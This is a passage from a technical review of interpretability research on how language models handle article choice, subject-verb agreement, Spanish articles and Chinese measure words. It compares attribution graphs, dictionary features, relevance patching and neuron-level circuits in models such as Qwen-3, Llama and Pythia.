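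Setting the features for the coming word to zero made the correct article less likely on *an* prompts, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on *a* prompts. The results on *an* prompts also held for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so in these models the features for the coming word can affect the article, even though they often fail to do so. The number of active features helps explain this failure. These two models had far fewer active features for the coming word on the *an* prompts they got wrong than on those they got right. The 14-billion model had many in both cases, and the two smallest models had few in either.

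Part of this pattern could arise simply because one intervention was tested on successes and the other on failures. Almost any disturbance can spoil a correct answer, and a model that is wrong has room to improve. Hanna and Ameisen therefore repeated both interventions on the same number of random features active at the same word. Setting these features to zero sometimes hurt performance, but multiplying them by five did not improve it, so the fivefold boost is the better evidence. A stricter control would use random features with the same influence on the output, since the features for the coming word probably have more influence than average.

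The results so far would also fit a simpler mechanism, in which the accounting feature raises the score of *an* directly because the direction it writes happens to point towards *an* in the model's output. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features held fixed, leaving only direct effects on the output. The effects became much weaker, and the fivefold boost did harm as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, which fits the graph.

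In another experiment, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the same features while the models continued children's stories. The models often wrote the boosted word but seldom put *a* or *an* directly before it. They take this as further evidence against a direct effect. It also means that a feature for *accountant* is not enough to produce an article. The context must also call for one, as it does in *Someone who handles financial records is*.

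The graphs show less clearly how much of the prediction these features explain. On *an* prompts, more of the influence passed through them when the model was right than when it was wrong, but the share was never large. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that much of the rest comes from features that promote either form of the article. Tracing the difference between *an* and *a* would test this, because such features should lose most of their influence.

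### Why only the rarer form responds

A default preference for *a* can explain why the interventions changed *an* but not *a*. Suppose the model favours *a* over *an* by 2 in log odds whenever an article is due, and a feature for a word that begins with a vowel shifts this by 3 towards *an*. Counting only the two articles, *an* then has a probability of 73%. Setting the feature to zero lowers it to 12%. If the feature shifts the log odds by only 1, *an* has a probability of 27%, and multiplying the feature by five raises it to 95%. Features for words that begin with a consonant need not affect the article, because the default already gives *a*.

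This resembles the privative account of number in Pythia, in which the model marks plural nouns and treats singular as the default. Here the model would mark words that take *an* and leave all others unmarked. A ceiling effect could also explain part of the result, because removing one source of support for *a* changes little when the model already gives *a* a probability near 1. But a ceiling effect can't explain why boosting failed on the *a* prompts that a model got wrong.

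The verb task gave a similar asymmetry with singular and plural reversed. The interventions affected only prompts where *is* was correct, so the default was plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov had found a singular default in other prompts and models. The difference may come from the sentences used here, since *There were 5 dogs* contains a plural verb and a plural noun, and the instruction to repeat and complete the sentence encourages copying. If so, a default depends on context as well as grammar.

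The evidence for a default is weaker for verbs than for articles. The models never failed on *are* prompts, so Hanna and Ameisen could not test whether a boost would help there. These prompts also had fewer features for the upcoming number. Features for 1 were the most common, followed by 2 and 3, and features for larger numbers were rare. Either the models represent small numbers in a special way, or the transcoders fail to capture the larger ones.

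Otherwise the verb results support the same mechanism. The feature for 1 activates features that promote *is*, and holding all other features fixed weakened the interventions' effects, though less than with articles. The verb results are also harder to explain as stored phrases than the article results. The model may simply treat *an accountant* as one long word, but it is much less plausible that it stores *is 1 dog left* as a unit.

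### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The models mostly failed the Spanish task. None chose *el* every time it was correct. Recall of *la* rose with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and neither intervention had much effect. Hanna and Ameisen attribute these results to a lack of features for the coming word, even though the prompts have nearly the same form as the English ones. They suspect that Qwen-3 is not good enough at languages other than English and Chinese.

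The features they did find often fired on the English word, such as *octopus* for *pulpo*. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the model could not choose *el* from a feature for the meaning "octopus" alone. It would also have to retrieve the gender of the Spanish noun before writing that noun.

The experiment was more successful in Chinese, which requires a measure word between a number and a noun, somewhat like *head* in *four head of cattle*. The noun determines which measure word fits. For ten sentences, Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the coming noun and boosted those from another sentence. The models then switched to the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, and the rate rose with model size. The sample was small, and they chose these sentences because at least the larger models completed them as expected.

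This experiment also shows how to detect a step that the transcoders miss. The graphs often contained features for measure words in general but none for the specific measure word. When Hanna and Ameisen blocked all indirect effects, the interventions were only about half as effective. Later MLPs must therefore help convert the noun into its measure word, even where the graph has no feature for this step. The missing step is probably in the error nodes.

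### What frozen attention hides

In the accountant prompt, the features for the coming word are active on the same token at which the model chooses the article. That last step doesn't require moving information between tokens, so freezing attention does little harm. In subject–verb agreement, however, the model has to retrieve the grammatical number from an earlier noun.

In *The girls that the teacher sees*, a graph could show an edge from a plural feature at *girls* to a plural-verb feature at *sees*. The edge's weight includes the attention on *girls*, which the method takes as given. If the attention head had attended to *teacher* instead, the graph would contain an edge from a singular feature and would look just as complete. The graph shows that number information moved from *girls* to *sees*, but it doesn't explain why the head attended to *girls* rather than *teacher*, which is the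 step where the model has to use syntax or some substitute for it.

Ameisen and colleagues give a simple example of the same problem. After *I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt*, a model predicts *Sally*. Their graph shows only that the earlier *Sally* led to this prediction. An attention head attends to the word that followed the previous *Aunt*, but no edge represents how the head selects that word.

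An attribution graph may omit features that affect the verb only by changing attention weights. For example, a feature at *that* might help later heads find the subject but contribute nothing to what they copy, so it would have no edge to the verb. The boundary detectors in Marks and colleagues' circuits could include such features, because their method doesn't freeze attention.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that in Pythia, a plural noun makes a plural verb more likely mainly by suppressing a feature that promotes singular verbs. The suppressed feature is inactive on the plural prompt, so it does not appear in that prompt's graph. Comparing the graphs of a minimal pair would reveal it, because it should be active on the singular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues used such pairs to find suppressed features in a different task.

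None of the work described here seems to include an attribution graph for agreement across a relative clause. The closest is Hanna and colleagues' Gemma-2-2B graph for *The keys on the cabinet*, where the model must also choose between two nouns. Computing one for a relative clause would be easy, since a graph takes only a minute or two even for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model. Users of the website Neuronpedia had created over 7,000 graphs by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' review, so someone may have made one without publishing it.

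Labelling the graph takes longer, one to two hours by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model label graphs for Gemma-2-2B, but their method is poorly suited to grammar. Their instructions normally exclude groups of features for sentence structure, including any group that promotes *is* or a relative clause. They also filtered out predictions of very common function words when they collected 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia. These choices make sense for finding surprising facts about a model, but they would remove most of an agreement circuit.

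### Tracing attention through features

The score that decides how much a head attends from token $q$ to an earlier token $k$ depends on the activations at both. Leaving out normalisation and a constant factor, it is $h_q^{\top} W h_k$, where $W$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If a dictionary writes each activation as a sum of features with strengths $f_i$ and directions $v_i$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

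$$h_q^{\top} W h_k \approx \sum_{i}\sum_{j} f_i(q)\,f_j(k)\; v_i^{\top} W v_j.$$

The approximation leaves out the dictionary's constant and its errors. For agreement, we would hope to find a large term that pairs a feature at *sees*, such as "a main verb comes next", with a feature at *girls*, such as "subject of the main clause". But with 100 active features on each token, a single head has 10,000 pairs. Ameisen and colleagues add that the relevant behaviour may be spread over several heads, in which case studying each one separately could be misleading.

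In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had reproduced the method on open models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) still freeze attention in *CLT-Forge*, a library for training cross-layer transcoders, and describe attention attribution as an important next step.

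Other researchers study attention without a large dictionary. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for low-dimensional features that the model writes into tokens and that cause heads to attend to them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space of queries and keys into a few readable parts, then calculates how much each part contributes to an attention score and how much remains unexplained. Its examples in language models are heads that select words by semantic category and features that bind related items. Binding is similar to linking a verb to its subject, but none of these methods seems to have been tried on agreement.

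A more laborious approach is already possible with ordinary transcoders. In the same study of Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen examined rhyming couplets, where the model has to attend to the end of the first line to find the rhyme. Their graphs couldn't explain this attention, so they tested it separately. They strongly suppressed features that are active near the end of the second line and found the five heads whose attention to the end of the first line fell most. Then, in otherwise normal runs, they redirected only that attention to the marker at the start of the text. The models rhymed much less often, though suppressing the features had a larger effect.

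The same steps would work for *The girls that the teacher sees*. One could suppress each feature at *sees*, or at *that*, and measure how much attention moves from *girls* to *teacher*. If suppressing a feature shifted both the attention and the model's choice between *have* and *has*, that feature would be part of how the model finds the subject.

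## Agreement circuits built from neurons

Arora and colleagues tested whether agreement circuits can be built from the model's own neurons instead of dictionary features. They reran Marks and colleagues' agreement test, with its four sentence types, on Llama-3.1-8B and found neuron circuits about as small as the feature circuits, whereas Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than features. The results differ because Arora and colleagues used neurons from inside the MLP and estimated the neurons' effects with a better method.

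### Neurons inside the MLP

Marks and colleagues' MLP neurons were coordinates of the MLP's output, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 in each layer. Arora and colleagues instead use the 14,336 neurons in each MLP's hidden layer. Hidden neuron $i$ reads two directions, $g_i$ and $u_i$, from the input $x$ and writes one direction, $w_i$, to the output $y$:

$$h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad y = \sum_i h_i\, w_i.$$

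SiLU is the function $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The MLP applies it to each hidden neuron separately, which encourages individual hidden neurons to develop distinct roles during training. There is no comparable pressure on individual output coordinates. A hidden neuron can still have more than one role.

Arora and colleagues found that circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar scores. They used integrated gradients for both, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of neurons. The estimated effects of hidden neurons varied more and included more extreme values, so a few top neurons account for more of the total. The most influential hidden neurons were spread through the whole model, while the most influential output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers, too late to show much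 about how grammatical number reaches the verb.

### Relevance patching

With integrated gradients, hidden neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Relevance patching closed this gap. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, developed the method at the same time as Arora and colleagues. It has the same form as attribution patching:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{relp}}(a) = \tilde\nabla_a m\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

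The only difference is that $\tilde\nabla$ comes from a backward pass with modified rules, of which Llama needs four. The forward pass is unchanged.

| Part of the model | What it computes | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the vector divided by its size | treat the size as a constant |
| SiLU | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | treat $\sigma(z)$ as a constant |
| Attention | a weighted sum over earlier tokens | treat the weights as constants |
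| Product inside the MLP | one factor times another | halve the gradient |

Treating $\sigma(z)$ as a constant replaces the local slope of SiLU with the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point. These slopes can be very different. SiLU has its minimum near $z = -1.28$, where the local slope is zero, so attribution patching would find no effect for any earlier node that acts through this value. The line's slope there is 0.22, and using this slope gives the exact change in SiLU if $z$ became 0, but only an approximation for other changes in $z$.

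The halving rule corrects for double counting. With $\sigma$ held constant at $s$, a hidden neuron computes $h = s\,(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$. If $s$ is 0.5 and the two factors are 4 and 3, $h$ is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 for each, a total of 12. Without the correction, an estimate would double at every MLP on the path to the output. Arora and colleagues prove that the rules together conserve the total contribution from layer to layer.

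Conservation does not guarantee that each node's estimate is correct, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with exact effects on 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to complete a sentence with one of two names. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs, and it can disappear when the units are larger. When Arora and colleagues ran the *MIB* benchmark, whose circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLPs, the circuits from relevance patching and from a version of attribution patching for connections had the same average distance from the full model, 0.08.

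Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also repeated part of the agreement study in Pythia-70M, using Marks and colleagues' SAEs and three of the four sentence types. With relevance patching, they obtained feature circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, using one backward pass instead of ten steps. About 100 features again accounted for most of the preference, while it again took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. These neurons were apparently the same output coordinates as in the original study. If so, a better estimate alone does not make neuron circuits small, and using hidden neurons matters more than improving the estimate.

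The rule for attention has the same drawback as freezing attention in an attribution graph. If a neuron affects the verb only by changing where a head attends, its estimated effect is zero.

### About 200 neurons in Llama

For each sentence type, Arora and colleagues ranked the nodes on 300 pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others. With relevance patching, about 200 hidden neurons were enough to reach an average faithfulness close to 1 and an average completeness close to 0 across the four types. Llama has almost 460,000 hidden neurons per token.

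The SAE features came from Llama Scope, an existing collection of SAEs with eight times as many features as the activations have dimensions. Feature circuits scored about as well as neuron circuits of similar size, even though the comparison favoured the features by letting their circuits include error nodes and counting each as a single node.

The neuron circuits contain only MLP neurons. Attention heads are not nodes, so they presumably keep working during the test and can carry the subject's number to the verb without appearing in the circuit. Marks and colleagues' circuits include attention features, so 200 neurons in Llama are hard to compare with 100 nodes in Pythia. The neuron study also doesn't test transcoders on agreement, although their features are the closest counterpart to hidden neurons.

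Results for Gemma-2 were similar. In both the 2B and 9B models, circuits of hidden neurons were much smaller than circuits of MLP outputs and nearly as small as circuits of SAE features. Replacing the 2B model's dictionaries with ones four times as large made little difference. In Llama, when the researchers ranked nodes by comparing each activation with zero instead of using minimal pairs, circuits of hidden neurons were considerably smaller than those of any alternative, including SAE features. This is useful because most behaviours do not come with ready-made pairs.

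A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. Arora and colleagues also ranked the connections among the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8.

To see what the neurons respond to, they examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences such as *The secretaries near the cars have*. A hidden neuron in Llama can have a positive or negative activation, so it can respond to two kinds of text. These five were among the most influential (the first number is the layer).

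| Neuron | Token | Estimated effect | Text with positive activations | Text with negative activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17/4140 | *secretaries* | 0.11 | plural nouns in several languages | not described |
| 19/12056 | *secretaries* | 0.15 | plural forms of "can" in Spanish and Portuguese | plural subjects in English |
| 29/10537 | *cars* | 0.36 | before some forms of "be", such as Dutch *zijn* | before others, such as Italian *siano* |
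| 30/11158 | *cars* | 0.52 | the English pronoun *it* | Russian nouns and pronouns |
| 30/13476 | *cars* | 0.27 | ends of English phrases like *Chen and Sandino* | plural nouns and verbs in other languages |

Neuron 17/4140 matches a grammatical category about as well as the plural features in the dictionary studies do. Neuron 30/11158 has the largest effect of the five, but it combines an English pronoun with a mixture of Russian words that do not form a grammatical class. Labelling also took manual work. Arora and colleagues identified the plural pattern in 17/4140 by reading the examples, whereas the automatic description for its positive activations begins "words indicating qualities or categories".

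The list contains four neurons at the preposition *near*, and three of them, including 17/4140 and 19/12056, are also listed for the subject. Their estimated effects at *near* are small (below 0.06), but the pattern resembles the route in Pythia where information about number passes through the word after the subject.

### Eighteen neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues built a smaller circuit that does include attention. They used relevance patching to find candidate neurons, added a few found with another method, and then removed three of the 21 neurons because they hardly mattered. The final circuit has ten neurons at the subject in layers 1 to 12, one attention head in layer 13, and eight neurons at the last word before the verb in layers 14 and 15. They made several choices by hand and don't present the circuit as the smallest or best possible.

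They evaluated it with two measures based on the agreement gap $G$, the average log probability of the verb that fits the original prompt minus that of the other verb. On the original prompts, the gap is $G_{\text{clean}} = 3.48$, and on their partners with the opposite number it is $G_{\text{patch}} = -3.48$. Necessity measures how much of the gap disappears when the circuit's activations take their average values:

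$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{mean}}}{G_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} = 78\%.$$

Sufficiency measures how far the gap moves towards the partner's when the circuit's activations come from the partner:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{swap}}}{G_{\text{clean}} - G_{\text{patch}}} = \frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} = 83\%.$$

Necessity is close to completeness, but on a reversed scale. High sufficiency is easier to achieve than high faithfulness because the rest of the model keeps running normally. A sufficiency of 83% therefore shows that these 19 components can control the choice of verb, but not that they could do so without the rest of the model.

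For comparison, Yao and colleagues intervened on the same head and all hidden neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit. This gave a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%. They also left the circuit alone and replaced all the other neurons in that group with their values from a sentence with the opposite grammatical number. The gap stayed at 3.54, so almost all of the number signal within these layers and positions goes through the circuit.

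Neurons at the preposition, a weaker second head in layer 15 and the first MLP at the subject also contribute to agreement, but the circuit leaves them out. Yao and colleagues excluded the first MLP because averaging its output damaged the predictions too much. They suggest that this MLP may construct the number signal that the circuit then carries. If so, the circuit does not explain how the model recognises *keys* as plural, a step that the scores of Marks and colleagues' circuits also leave out.

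The table gives the circuit's scores on prepositional phrases, which Yao and colleagues used to find it, and on other sentences.

| Test sentences | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
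| No modifier | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia text | The eyes of the monument | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia test is weaker than it seems because a prepositional phrase follows the subject in nearly all of its 80 sentences, so it tests mostly new vocabulary. The circuit also worked with 13 new subject nouns (82% sufficiency) and 36 new pairs of verb forms (85%).

The circuit failed when an adverb preceded the verb, as in *The guard near the doctors often*. Sufficiency fell to 42%, although the model itself preferred the correct verb as strongly as before. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight late neurons may work only when the last word belongs to a noun phrase. But sufficiency was 80% after object relative clauses, which end in a verb such as *liked*. The cause must be more specific to adverbs, perhaps a separate set of late neurons.

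Five of the eight late neurons favour the wrong verb. Averaging all five increased the agreement gap by 25%. A search that only maximised the gap would have discarded them, but Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted to describe what the model does.

The circuit shrinks over long training. At several points in training, Yao and colleagues estimated how many neurons at the subject were needed to reach at least 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. In Pythia-1B the number fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 31 at the end, while accuracy went from 99.0% to 94.8%. In eight stable training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the number fell from between 345 and 766 to between 6 and 58. Two unstable runs ended with 30 and 255. A model can thus get agreement right with a large, diffuse set of neurons, and the final number varies about tenfold even between stable runs.

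### Choosing between neurons and features

The main advantage of neurons is that they are the model's actual activations. A neuron circuit has no reconstruction error, so it needs no error nodes, and there is no dictionary to train or load into memory. If Yao and colleagues had used dictionaries in their training study, they would have had to train new SAEs for every stage of eleven models and then match the features between stages. Neurons keep their place in the model, so it was easy to see that 18 of the 21 important subject neurons at step 18,000 were still in the set at the end of training.

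Dictionary features may be easier to label than neurons. Bricken and colleagues described polysemantic neurons in a hidden layer. Marks and colleagues' raters also preferred features to neurons, but those neurons were probably output coordinates, so the ratings are weak evidence about hidden neurons. Nobody seems to have asked people to rate both hidden neurons and features from the same agreement circuit.

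In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. He blames architectural problems and weak tools for the best-known cases of mixed neurons in an early image model. The forum user testingthewaters (2026) writes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that a related Goodfire post reports only a 2.9% increase in loss after removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model. This result is consistent with the small size of the agreement circuits, but it is not evidence that the remaining neurons correspond to grammatical categories.

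Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for principled ways of grouping neurons and better automatic descriptions, and have since built an automated system for both. Feature circuits have the same problem to a lesser degree, since Marks and colleagues also had to group their nodes by hand. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at Anthropic, where Ameisen and colleagues developed their attribution graphs, has shifted from full mechanistic explanation towards nearer-term safety work. Progress on complete circuits may therefore have to come from other groups.

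Neurons are also poorly suited to describing how attention moves grammatical number between tokens, because attention applies no nonlinear function to the individual coordinates of what it copies. Yao and colleagues used labelled pairs to learn a single direction in the 256-dimensional output of their circuit's attention head. This direction had a necessity and a sufficiency of 71% each, slightly higher than the whole head's scores. The other 255 dimensions together had slightly negative scores. The most compact description of agreement in Pythia-1B therefore combines individual neurons in the MLPs with a learned direction in the attention head.
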